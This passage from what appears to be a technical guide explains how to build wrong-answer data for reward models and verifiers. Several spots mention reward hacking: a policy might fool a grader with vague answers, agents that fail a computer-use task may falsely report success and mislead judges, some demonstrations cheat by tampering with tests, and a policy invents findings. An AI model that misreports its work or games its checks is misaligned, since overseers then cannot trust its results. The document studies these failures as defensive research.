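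Shuffling, repeating and copying text takes only a few lines of code. Solway (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning*, used all three to train a reward model for summaries of conversations and news articles. The training set had five kinds of negative, with as many of each kind as there were correct summaries: random tokens, the summary of another text, the correct summary with its words shuffled, a summary that starts well and then repeats itself, and a copy of the input. Models trained only to imitate correct summaries often make the last two mistakes.

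The reward model predicted a score at every token. The target was 1 throughout a correct summary and 0 throughout a negative, and each negative had a weight of 1/5 to balance the two classes. These targets conflict when a negative starts well, because the same opening words get 1 in one example and 0 in another. The best score for such an opening is $1/(1 + 1/5) = 0.83$. Recording where the repetition starts, and using zeros only from there, would remove the conflict.

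Solway then used the scores to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The table compares it with the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. BLEURT is a learned measure of how close a summary is to the reference, and length is how many more words the summary has than the reference.

| Model | Conversations, BLEURT | Extra words | News, BLEURT | Extra words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.57 | 12.7 | 0.37 | 42.0 |
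| Reinforcement learning | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.48 | −1.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, cleaned up | 0.58 | 5.8 | 0.49 | −1.8 |

The clean-up, which deleted everything after the first line break, closed the gap, so the policy had mostly learned to stop in time. Even that may not be due to the negatives, because training also subtracted 2.5 for every token beyond the reference length, more than the reward model could give for any token. There was no control with the length penalty alone.

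Crudely damaged answers prevent label collapse and teach a scorer to reject broken text. Current policy models seldom write broken text, so a training set needs few of these answers.

### Rule-based edits

A program can also change the parts of an answer that carry facts. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) did this in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* for FactCC, a model that checks whether a sentence agrees with a news article. They took sentences from articles and either replaced a name or number with another from the same article, swapped a pronoun for another of the same type, or added or removed a "not". If the replacement names and numbers came from elsewhere, FactCC could spot the edit by looking for words that aren't in the article. The procedure produced about a million examples, half of them wrong.

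For the dinner email, similar rules could change the day, replace the host's name or delete the sentence that declines the invitation. The deletion is harder to automate because the program has to identify which sentence meets which requirement of the task.

Simple rules also leave the rest of the answer unchanged. In the kennel solution, "2 × 3 = 8" comes just before "15 + 6 = 21", so a scorer can find the error by noticing that the next step uses 6 instead of 8. Policies seldom make this kind of error because they usually carry a mistake forward. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, avoid this inconsistency by working with logic problems in symbolic form. Their program builds a correct chain of steps, corrupts one, and recomputes every later step as if the corrupted one were true. It then turns both chains into ordinary language, using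 the same names and background for each.

Their label is the position of the first step that doesn't follow from the steps before it. A team also has to decide whether to label later steps wrong, label them right or leave them out of the loss. In the recomputed kennel solution, for example, "8 + 6 = 14" is correct arithmetic on a wrong number. Leaving such a step out is the safest choice if the verifier only has to find the first mistake.

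### Edits written by a language model

A language model can introduce errors that are hard to produce with rules, such as averaging the two breeds' appetites without accounting for the number of dogs of each breed. An intermediate method is to blank out part of a correct answer and let a model fill the gap. *CLIFF*, a 2021 method for training more faithful summarisers, uses both name swaps and model-filled blanks. From a sentence about an owl found in Flintshire, it makes one negative by swapping in "Bettisfield", another place in the article, and a second by letting a model fill the blank with "a field in South Yorkshire".

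*VersaPRM* (2025) describes a method for corrupting whole reasoning steps. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct receives a question and a solution, picks a step where the reasoning could plausibly go wrong, and rewrites it to contain an error, in the style of the other steps. It also gives the step's number and explains the error. There are five kinds of error: contradicting an earlier step, adding irrelevant information, stating a false fact, making a false assumption and misreading the question. Each prompt offers only two of these, chosen at random, to make the model vary its errors. The method produced 73,829 steps labeled wrong, though those that are merely irrelevant may still be true.

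*Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a list of errors to insert into correct calls to software tools, such as a missing parameter or a value of the wrong type. The damaged calls were hard to learn from because they differ from the correct ones by only a few tokens. When Cui and colleagues trained a policy directly on the pairs, the gradient nearly vanished and the probability of the correct call fell along with that of the wrong one, so they switched to a loss that treats each call separately.

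A pairwise reward model can have a similar problem. The gradient of its loss with respect to the last layer's weights is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))(h_c - h_r)$, where $\Delta$ is the score difference and $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the representations of the two answers. If the answers are nearly identical, the gradient is close to zero at first. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) adds a loss term that pushes the representations of a program and its damaged copy apart. For one type of bug, removing the term lowered the share of warnings that were correct from 65% to 60%, and the number of bugs found changed little.

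Model-written wrong answers can be almost as useful as human-written ones. *PNEG* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to write replies that share a conversation's topic but don't fit it, then used them to train models that pick the right reply out of six. On tests with misleading replies written by people, a BERT model trained with random replies as wrong answers picked correctly 67% of the time. Adding GPT-3's wrong replies raised this to 94%, and adding human-written ones raised it to 95%. However, GPT-3's prompt contained human-written examples from the dataset that supplied the test, so style may explain part of the gain. In a second dataset, the same kind of training lowered accuracy against random replies from 82% to 77%, which is another reason to keep some mismatched pairs.

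### How Plan-RewardBench combines its sources

In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of an AI agent's work on a task, including its tool calls and their outputs. About 70% of the trajectories are natural attempts by several models at the same tasks. Another 22% are minimal edits by a language model, and 8% are rule-based edits.

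The rules drop or swap a constraint, introduce a budget mistake, add a needless tool call, or make the agent repeat a failed call unchanged. The minimal edits start from the best trajectories. The editing model may change only the text the user sees, not the recorded tool calls and outputs, and should introduce one fault while keeping the style the same. For instance, an agent might find flights under the user's old budget after the user has lowered it. Wang, Hu and colleagues discard edits that change the user's request, accidentally contradict a tool output, or make the pair easy to tell apart by length or format.

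Even the best judge tested, Qwen-Plus, chose the better trajectory only 70% of the time. The paper breaks down its main results by task type and difficulty, but not by how the worse trajectory was made, so it isn't clear whether edited or natural failures were harder to detect. Some evidence suggests that the mixture measures something useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues used five of the scorers to choose among four attempts at each task in a different tool-use benchmark. Qwen-Plus raised the score from 48.7 to 55.1, while a judge that was near chance on Plan-RewardBench raised it only to 49.4.

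### When the scorer learns to detect editing

The main risk of editing is that the scorer learns to recognise edited text, just as it can learn to recognise wrong options written by a language model. Rule-based edits also leave traces, such as a name in an odd position or an ungrammatical negation.

The remedy is to make harmless edits to correct answers as well. Kryściński and colleagues translated sentences into another language and back, which rewords them while usually keeping their meaning, and labelled the results correct. They then applied the harmful edits to both the original and the reworded sentences, so that rewording alone didn't predict the label. They also duplicated or deleted random words in examples of both classes, so that clumsy wording didn't predict the label either.

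Keeping the untouched originals weakens this control. Suppose each correct answer appears in three versions: untouched, harmlessly edited and damaged. A scorer that only detects editing can mark every untouched answer as right, which alone cuts its loss from 0.637 to 0.462. Without the untouched versions, every answer is edited and half are right, so detecting an edit gives no advantage.

The harmless edit should also resemble the harmful one. Rewording a whole sentence is a poor control for swapping a single number. For the kennel solution, better controls would be writing 5 × 3 instead of 3 × 5, or "seven days" instead of "a week". If a language model makes the harmful edits, the team can use the same model for the harmless ones, with nearly the same prompt but asking for a change that keeps the answer correct. Plan-RewardBench has no matching step for its better trajectories, so anyone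 who trains on pairs made this way should add one.

Length needs a separate check. In most parts of Plan-RewardBench, the better and worse trajectories have about the same average length. But in the 51 pairs about refusing unsafe requests, the worse trajectories average 2,233 tokens and the better ones 1,219, so a scorer could do well on many of these pairs by preferring the shorter trajectory.

### Edits that leave the answer correct

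Some edits fail to introduce an error. For example, replacing the third step of the kennel solution with "the Bulldogs eat 42 kg a week" produces a step that is still true. Chi and Wang use a program to test whether the edited step can be derived from the steps before it, and they reject the edit if it can. For structural errors, such as applying a rule backwards, the statement may still be true, so they instead check that the step breaks the intended order or direction.

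For ordinary text, the team has to rely on a judge that did not make the edit. Wang, Hu and colleagues collected three scores for each trajectory and took the median. They sent large disagreements to a second review and discarded cases that stayed unclear. They also compared the two members of each pair directly. Two people then judged 291 pairs, and their agreement was substantial in all four families of tasks. The models that judged the edits were different from those that wrote them, but GPT-5 wrote some of the edits and a related model, GPT-5.1, was one of the judges.

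Even an imperfect check helps. Suppose that 10% of edits leave the answer correct, and that a judge catches 80% of these but also discards 5% of the good negatives. The share of false negatives then falls from 10% to 2.3%. However, the discarded negatives will probably be the subtle ones, because the judge keeps only answers with errors it can detect. A program is therefore a better choice than a judge where it can check the edit.

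### Artificial errors compared with real ones

A model trained on clean edits can still learn the wrong thing if real errors look different. FactCC, which was trained on rule-based edits, reached 74% accuracy on 503 sentences from real summarisation models, with both classes weighted equally, compared with about 52% for models trained on existing datasets for related tasks. But the paper reports that most of FactCC's mistakes involved errors of common sense, which were hard to turn into rules.

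Goyal and Durrett (2021) tested the approach more thoroughly in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. Models trained on artificial errors scored over 90% on held-out artificial errors, but did much worse on summaries produced by summarization models. The table gives the range of scores across several model designs, in percent, where 50 is chance. CNN/DM and XSum are collections of news summaries, and XSum's are shorter and more freely worded.

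| Training data | Real errors, CNN/DM | Real errors, XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based edits | 72–77 | 51–54 |
| Low-ranked paraphrases by a model | 64–72 | 52–54 |
| 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries | 56 at best | 66–79 |

The kind of error seems to explain these results. In XSum, 60% of the summarisation model's errors added information that wasn't in the article, while the rules mostly rearranged names and numbers from the article. In CNN/DM, most errors came from shortening or merging sentences so that an event had the wrong participants or place. In the last row, real errors from XSum were almost useless for CNN/DM, which suggests that artificiality isn't the whole problem. The training errors need to match those the scorer will have to detect.

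The same experiments suggest that recording where an error is helps. On the human-labelled data, a model trained to identify which words were wrong reached 79% on XSum, while the same design trained on only one label per summary reached 71%.

In bug detection, He and colleagues separated the effect of artificial errors from the effect of the base rate of bugs. They trained a detector on equal numbers of correct programs and programs with injected bugs, and it was almost perfect on a test set made the same way. When they replaced the injected bugs in the test set with real ones from GitHub, the share of bugs it found fell by 56%. After they added correct code in a realistic proportion, only 3% of its warnings were right.

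They then tried several ways of training, with about 150,000 injected bugs and a few hundred real ones for each type of bug. All figures below are for real bugs among a realistic amount of correct code.

| Training | Wrong variable: warnings that were right | Bugs found | Wrong operator: warnings that were right | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs only, balanced | 3% | 35% | 10% | 49% |
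| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 48% | 26% |
| Everything mixed together | 6% | 24% | 13% | 42% |
| Injected bugs, then injected bugs among mostly correct code | 36% | 6% | 27% | 6% |
| Injected bugs, then real bugs among mostly correct code | 65% | 14% | 52% | 44% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the second phase used injected or real bugs, so the real bugs account for the difference. But real bugs alone were too few to teach the detector to find wrong variables. Injected bugs were useful as a first stage, and a few hundred real ones then made the detector usable. Mixing the two kinds worked badly because the injected bugs far outnumbered the real ones.

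The gap may be narrower today, because these detectors were small and current language models can already recognise many errors. Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. Chi and Wang's verifier helped with real outputs in its own field. When it chose among eight answers to logic problems by Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy was 59.1%, against 52.8% with the untrained model as the scorer and 57.5% with the best comparison verifier. On ProcessBench, which contains real mistakes in maths solutions, training raised the combined score from 4.1 to only 19.2. ProcessBench differs from the training data in subject as well as in the kind of error, so this result can't be attributed to artificial errors alone.

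*VersaPRM*'s training data already contained about 47,000 solutions with natural mistakes. Adding the 73,829 edited steps reportedly helped only in subjects far from maths, and only when the scores were used to weight a vote among answers. This suggests that edits add little once a team has many natural errors. In the robot tests on RoboArena, constructed negatives also brought no gain on natural failures. No trial has yet trained two copies of a current model, one on artificial errors and one on an equal number of natural errors from the same subject, and tested both on natural errors.

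### Choosing errors that a model would make

Until there is such a trial, it is sensible to copy the errors of the policy that the verifier will score. The team can read 50 to 100 of the policy's failures, sort them by kind, and make edits in roughly the same proportions. *CLIFF* uses name swaps because over 55% of its labelled errors of one type involved names. Goyal and Durrett sorted the errors in 100 XSum summaries, which was enough to show that the standard edits missed most of them. If the dinner-email policy gets the day right but often accepts the invitation by mistake, changing the day is wasted effort.

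The proportions go out of date as the policy improves. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) replaces the fixed list with a second model that learns to write errors the verifier misses, while the verifier learns to catch them. Across several maths benchmarks, the model guided by this verifier was 3.4 percentage points more accurate than with the best existing step verifier, and 5.3 points more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of task. Because the easiest way to get a step past a good verifier is to write a correct one, the error-writing model needs an outside check on every edit.

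## Sampling answers from models and checking them against the known correct one

An edited answer contains an error that someone expects a model to make. To collect errors that a model actually makes, a team can have the model attempt the task and compare its answer with the correct one already in the data. The team can check any number of attempts against the same recorded answer. The recorded answer to the kennel problem is 147 kg, so solutions that end in 49 or 98 are wrong.

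The procedure is short:

1. Sample several answers to each task from a model, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Discard answers that break off early or don't give exactly one final answer.
3. Compare each final answer with the recorded one, called the reference, and label the whole answer right if they match and wrong if they don't.
4. Balance the right and wrong answers.

This method works only for tasks where any answer that doesn't match the known correct one is wrong. In the running example, it works for the 4,000 classification tasks but not for the 6,000 open-ended ones, which have many good answers.

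### What 16 samples yield

Suppose a team samples 16 answers to each of three maths problems. The policy solves the easy one 95% of the time, the medium one 50% and the hard one 5%. The table gives averages, where a pair is one right and one wrong answer to the same problem.

| Problem | Right answers | Wrong answers | Possible pairs | Chance that all 16 have the same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
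| Easy | 15.2 | 0.8 | 11.4 | 44% |
| Medium | 8 | 8 | 60 | 0.003% |
| Hard | 0.8 | 15.2 | 11.4 | 44% |

Sampling yields few incorrect answers to the easy problem and few correct ones to the hard problem. Each problem's sampled answers all get the same label almost half the time, which leaves no pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

The three problems together give equal numbers of right and wrong answers on average, 24 of each, but a scorer that uses only the difficulty of each problem would still be 80% accurate, and its cross-entropy loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.363. It would be useless for best-of-N selection, since it gives every answer to the same problem the same score. The team should therefore balance the labels within each problem. Keeping equal numbers of right and wrong answers to each problem leaves about 16 of the 48 samples, so giving the rarer label more weight wastes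 less data. A pairwise loss avoids the issue, because both answers in a pair belong to the same problem.

Sampling more answers helps, but very easy or very hard problems can require many samples. Collecting four wrong answers to the easy problem takes about 80 samples on average. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) aims for four wrong answers to each maths problem, sampled from a model. If the model keeps answering an easy problem correctly, the method falls back on edits, such as swapping an operator or flipping a sign. It uses the wrong answers to compute labels for the steps of a solution, rather than training on them directly. A team that uses the same fallback to create training examples should also make harmless edits to right answers, as with any edited negatives.

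When none of the sampled answers to a hard problem is right, the reference solution can serve as the right answer. But then every right answer to those problems comes from a person and every wrong one from a model, so the scorer can learn to tell who wrote an answer rather than whether it is correct. Sampling 64 answers instead of 16 gives a 96% chance of at least one right answer to a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time. If the policy still never succeeds, the team can leave the problem out. This does little harm to best-of-N selection, since a scorer can't pick a right answer that isn't among the candidates.

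### The method from 2021 to 2026

Cobbe and colleagues used this procedure in 2021 for their original verifier. They fine-tuned a model on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled the 750,000 solutions by their final answers alone. They stopped fine-tuning after two passes through the data because further passes made the solutions less varied, and so less useful for training the verifier. With more passes, the model became slightly better at solving a problem in one attempt, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell.

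Labelling by final answer also lets the verifier fit the labels by memorising the answer to each training problem. In the kennel problem, for example, every right solution ends in 147 and no wrong one does. Cobbe and colleagues found that verifiers were not worth using when the training set was small, and they blamed this kind of overfitting. Training the verifier to predict the label after every token, not just the last, slowed early training but gave better final results. They suggest that this pushes the verifier to judge the reasoning throughout the solution. Because the verifier can memorise answers, a team should prefer more problems to more samples per problem, and should validate on different problems, not just new solutions to the training problems.

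In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) updated the solution-generating model between rounds of sampling, whereas the 2021 work kept it fixed. In each of three rounds, they sampled 16 solutions per problem. They added the correct solutions to the data for fine-tuning the next policy, and added all the solutions, correct and incorrect, to the verifier's training set. For programming tasks, which have no single correct program, they counted a solution as correct if it passed the task's tests.

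They then formed pairs from the right and wrong solutions to each problem and trained the verifier with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method more often used to train policies. The verifier $V$ is itself a language model, and its score is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{V(y \mid x)}{G(y \mid x)}$$

where $G$ is the model fine-tuned on the original solutions and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to these scores. Training thus makes right solutions more probable under $V$ and wrong ones less probable, relative to $G$. When choosing among new solutions, Hosseini and colleagues ranked them by $V(y \mid x)$ alone. In their experiments, this worked better than a verifier trained on separate right/wrong labels.

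Recent work still uses the simple version. To build its small verifier, *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* sampled 16 answers to each of about 7,300 maths problems, labelled them by checking them against the known answers, and trained a single extra layer with cross-entropy. Weighting votes by the verifier's scores improved modestly on an ordinary majority vote. Accuracy rose from 70.0% to 72.7% with two answers per problem, where a plain vote can't break a tie, but only from 77.5% to 78.2% with eight.

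*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as the policy and the verifier. At each training step, the model answers each problem in a batch of maths problems eight times, a program labels the answers by checking them against the references, and the model earns a reward for correctly judging a selection of them. Most answers are wrong early in training and most are right later, so Chen and colleagues make each selection half right and half wrong. They also draw the answers from many different problems and drop any problem that the model got wrong all eight times. Right and wrong answers are still not balanced within each problem, so a problem's difficulty can help the model predict the label.

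### How reliable the grader is

A program can compare two numbers, but deciding whether two answers in words match usually takes a person or a language model. Chandak and colleagues measured how much seeing the reference answer helps a model grader. Qwen2.5-7B answered the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, and a rule-based program supplied the true labels. Some graders checked whether each answer matched the reference, while others judged it without seeing the reference.

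They report agreement as Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\pi = \frac{a - e}{1 - e}$$

Here $a$ is the share of answers on which the grader and the program agree, and $e$ is the share expected by chance. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. About half of the answers were right, so $e$ is about 0.5 and π can be converted to approximate error rates.

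| Grader | Reference | Scott's π | Approximate share of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | yes | 0.97 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek v3, 671 billion parameters | yes | 0.98 | 1% |
| DeepSeek v3, 671 billion parameters | no | 0.72 | 14% |

A small model that had the reference answer was far more accurate than a model almost 400 times its size that did not have it. Recognising that two answers are equivalent is usually easier than working out whether an answer is correct.

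Even an error rate of 1.5% can cause problems, especially where one label is rare. The next table shows what share of the answers a grader labels right are actually wrong, assuming it mislabels right and wrong answers at the same rate.

| Policy's success rate on the problem | Grader with 1.5% errors | Grader with 14% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 14% |
| 5% | 22% | 76% |

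The reverse happens on easy problems, where 22% or 76% of the answers labelled wrong are actually right. Balancing the labels within each problem then makes the errors matter more, because it keeps or upweights every answer with the rarer label. There are few of these answers, so the team can send them to a second grader.

Graders without a reference may also accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones. Chandak and colleagues also had people grade answers to MMLU-Pro and to GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. When DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini graded without the reference, more than 80% of their mistakes were accepting wrong answers. On hard problems, this would put even more wrong answers among the positives. Recent models that saw the reference agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

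These results apply only to questions that have one correct answer and are specific enough to be answered without a list of options. If a task asks for any graph that contains a cycle, comparing the answer with a reference graph is the wrong test, and a program that looks for a cycle is better. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a policy could fool the grader by giving vague answers or listing several. Requiring exactly one final answer should prevent listing, but not vague answers.

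### Right answers marked wrong, and bad reasoning marked right

A policy may answer the kennel problem with "0.147 tonnes" or "21 × 7 kg", and a program that looks for "147" will mark both wrong. These false negatives are systematic. If the policy often gives weights in tonnes, the verifier learns that answers in tonnes are wrong, and more data from the same grader reinforces the mistake. The team can run the program first and send the answers it rejects to a language model that is given the reference answer. The team should also read some of the rejected answers to easy problems, where false negatives make up the largest share of the negatives.

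The opposite error is harder to find. A solution can reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning, and a check of the final answer will still mark it correct, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged in 2021. This is probably more common when there are few possible answers, because guessing then works more often. If a policy can work out the right label for 40% of four-way classification tasks and guesses at random on the rest, it will be right 55% of the time, and 27% of those right answers will be guesses. For the message about the late parcel, it might give the right label for the wrong reason, such as "delivery, because the customer wants to send the parcel back".

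A sampled solution can reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. Labeling it correct is accurate if the verifier only has to predict whether the final answer is correct, but it is an error if users will read the explanation or if the score will train a policy, because the label then rewards the bad reasoning. In those cases, the team can have a second grader read the reasoning, or can label the individual steps.

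### Which model to sample from

The reference check works on answers from any model, but the choice of model determines which errors the verifier is trained on. A weak model is inexpensive to run and makes many mistakes, but if the right answers come from a stronger model, the verifier can learn to recognise weak writing instead of wrong answers.

The 2026 version of *EduAlign*, by Song, Lu and colleagues, trains a reward model for educational answers. GPT-5 wrote 12,390 of the training answers. To add low-quality examples, the researchers collected another 15,000 answers to the same questions from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They had no reference answers to check against, so they used a rubric to score answers from 0 to 5 for helpfulness, personalisation and creativity. The risk is that, if the small models' answers usually score low, the reward model can predict much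 of the score by recognising their style.

The results suggest that the reward model learned more than that. Its scores correlated with those of education experts at 0.76 to 0.89 on 500 answers, all written by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning with the reward model also raised experts' average rating of a 7-billion-parameter policy from 3.77 to 4.40 out of 5. But a test on GPT-5's answers can't show whether the reward model would score a sound but clumsily written answer too low, or a fluent but wrong one too high. To rule out this shortcut, the team can sample both right and wrong answers from the same model.

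The obvious model to sample from is the policy that the verifier will score, since the verifier has to catch that policy's mistakes. But the samples become less representative as the policy improves. A policy that used to leave out one of the Shepherds may now count the dogs correctly and make a subtler mistake that is missing from the verifier's training data. Hosseini and colleagues got better results from their three rounds of 16 samples than from a single round of 48 from the initial model, the same total, and they argue that better policies produce harder negatives. But the policy that generated the test solutions had also improved, so harder negatives may explain only part of the gain. Scoring one fixed set of solutions with both verifiers would separate the two effects.

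A verifier trained on one model's mistakes can also learn to recognize another model's. Chen and colleagues tested their models on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which supplied none of the training samples. The table gives the percentage of solutions judged correctly.

| Model | Before training | Trained only to solve problems | Trained only to judge its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
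| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Learning to judge helped all three models, but learning to solve problems helped the largest one almost as much. These results cover only mathematics, and the solutions came from a related family of models, so they don't show that a verifier doesn't need fresh samples. A reasonable schedule is to resample whenever the verifier's accuracy on the policy's latest answers drops, and to keep some older samples so that it can still detect older mistakes.

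### Collecting failed computer-use runs

Some tasks end in a changed state instead of a written answer. When a computer-using agent edits a spreadsheet, for example, someone has to decide from the record of the run whether it succeeded. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a human-labelled test set of 1,019 such runs and a much larger training set for reward models. Labelling the test set took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per run, so people could not also label the training set by hand.

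Sun and colleagues deliberately collected many failures for the training set. They used agents of varying ability from five model families. Part of the data comes from running a strong agent and a much weaker one on the same tasks. They tried to exclude runs that failed only because a website blocked the agent or the network broke down. In the first stage of training, 41% of the examples were failures.

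They had no references, so they had several strong models judge each run and kept it only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous. This removed about 15% of the runs. Agreement is weaker evidence than a match with a reference, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges, and the most common error for every one was accepting an incomplete task. The judges relied heavily on the agent's account. Removing the text of its thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changes to the screenshots altered only 5–7%. If an agent fails but confidently reports success, all the judges may believe it, and the run then enters the training set labelled as a success.

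Sun and colleagues' base models also accepted too many failures. The table shows the percentage of successes accepted and failures caught, before training and after both stages. The hard set contains 284 of the test runs, most of which the human annotators disagreed about.

| Model | Successes accepted, all | Failures caught, all | Successes accepted, hard | Failures caught, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
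| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.9 | 59.9 | 97.7 | 14.1 |
| The same, trained | 86.6 | 86.0 | 66.3 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 92.4 | 74.5 | 83.7 | 36.9 |
| The same, trained | 85.0 | 86.2 | 68.6 | 60.1 |

On the hard set, the smabase model approved almost everything, including 86% of the failures. The first stage of training, on about 97,000 examples, corrected much of this, but the model still often mistook failures for successes. Sun and colleagues therefore added a second stage of reinforcement learning on about 3,100 runs, most of them failures of this kind. They looked for runs on which the model's most likely verdict was wrong but some of its sampled verdicts were right, so it had a correct verdict to learn from. A correct verdict in the required format earned a reward of 1, and an incorrect one earned 0.1.

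After the second stage, the model caught more failures but accepted fewer successes, and its overall ability to tell them apart stayed about the same. A team whose verifier outputs a probability could try for a similar effect by raising the acceptance threshold, with almost no extra work. The gains over the base models are more convincing evidence for the training set as a whole, because they hold on human labels and on both sets. They also suggest that the judges' shared mistakes didn't ruin the labels. When a program can inspect a task's result, such as a spreadsheet that must contain a particular total, checking the file directly would avoid those mistakes.

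## Treating unchecked outputs as wrong, and correcting for those that are right

A team can't tell whether a new email politely declines a dinner by comparing it with a recorded answer, so it may label new answers without checking them. For each of the 6,000 open-ended tasks in the running example, the team labels the recorded human answer right and one answer sampled from its policy wrong.

Treating all of a policy's unchecked outputs as negatives takes little work, but it labels the policy's successes as wrong too. If the policy succeeds on 40% of the tasks, a set of 6,000 negatives will contain 2,400 correct outputs.

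### Training the scorer and the policy in turn

The approach comes from imitation learning for simulated bodies and robots, where Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in 2016. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, describe it as a game between two models, which runs as a loop:

1. Run the current policy and give all of its behaviour the label "wrong".
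2. Train a scorer $D$ with cross-entropy to separate this behaviour from expert demonstrations.
3. Train the policy with the reward $-\log(1-D)$, which is high when the scorer takes its behaviour for an expert's.
4. Start again with the new policy.

In theory the loop ends when the scorer can no longer tell the two apart.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) used no separate scorer in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. In each round, their model answered the prompts of an instruction-tuning set. A loss much like DPO's then made the recorded answers more probable and the model's own answers less probable. The average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a group of benchmarks, rose from 58.14 to 63.16, while further ordinary fine-tuning on the same data had stopped helping. The loss reaches its optimum only when the model's answers have the same distribution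 as the recorded ones, so the quality of the recorded answers limits how much the model can improve.

In 2025, Cai and colleagues returned to an explicit scorer, but had it compare an expert's answer with the policy's answer to the same question. The scorer either picks which answer is the expert's or declares a tie. On maths problems, its reward was 1 for a correct pick, 0 for a wrong pick and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie has the higher expected reward whenever the scorer's confidence in its pick is below 55%. After about 150 training steps, it declared a tie around 70% of the time. Removing the tie option lowered a small policy's accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%, though each figure has a standard deviation of almost 2 points. Showing the scorer one answer at a time lowered accuracy to 36.9%.

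This scorer appears to have learned more than how to tell who wrote an answer. The best evidence is a knockout tournament among the policy's own answers, where recognising the expert's work can't help. With 16 answers per problem, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 53.6%.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) used a separate scorer so that it could be larger than the policy. The scorer reads one answer and estimates the probability that the answer is a reference, and this probability is the policy's only reward. The table gives results, in percent, for three tasks whose answers a program could check. In Countdown-Code, the task is to find an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and the last task is to work out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure.

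| Task | Smaller scorer | Larger scorer | Exact checker as reward | Fine-tuning on references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication | 86.1 | 94.9 | 93.8 | 0.5 |
| Countdown-Code | 71.8 | 87.8 | 85.8 | 44.9 |
| Molecular formulas | 77.3 | 81.6 | 67.9 | 94.5 |

The larger scorers have 4 billion parameters for multiplication and 32 billion for the other two tasks. They did as well as an exact checker, although Bou and colleagues trained for longer with them than with the checker. On molecular formulas, plain imitation beat every other method.

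### What the scorer learns as the policy improves

Emails leave much more room for style than numbers and formulas do, and style becomes more useful to the scorer as the policy gets better. Suppose the scorer sees equal numbers of human and policy answers and can detect only whether an answer is good. The next table gives the lowest loss it can reach. A loss of 0.693 means it has learned nothing.

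| Share of policy answers that are good | Score of a good answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 40% | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.66 |

A scorer that detects who wrote the answer can bring the loss to zero in every row. Judging quality achieves most of that reduction when the policy is weak but almost none when it is strong. With a strong policy, nearly all of the remaining loss rewards attention to style.

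Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, saw this when they trained a policy to fix bugs. When the only reward came from a scorer that distinguishes human outputs from model outputs, the policy learned to make small edits, as people do, but did not get better at fixing bugs. Multiplying the scorer's output by the result of unit tests raised accuracy from 50% to 65%. For stories, a scorer given the full text relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories fluctuated during training.

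Bou and colleagues argue that such cues need no separate correction, because once the policy matches the references in length and format, these features stop predicting the label and the scorer has to rely on less superficial ones. Their results support this for large scorers. Damani and colleagues got no meaningful gain from the scorer alone on Countdown-Code, but their scorer had only 3 billion parameters, and a tenth of its demonstrations showed cheating by tampering with the test.

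The argument holds only if the policy keeps changing. If a team samples 6,000 answers once and trains a verifier on them, the stylistic differences stay in the data uncorrected. A convincing imitation can also be false. Bou and colleagues also trained a policy to write abstracts for grant proposals from the title alone. Biomedical researchers who saw a real and a generated abstract mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, up from 44% before training. Some of the generated abstracts cite preliminary findings, which the policy must have invented.

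### Subtracting the right answers from the pool

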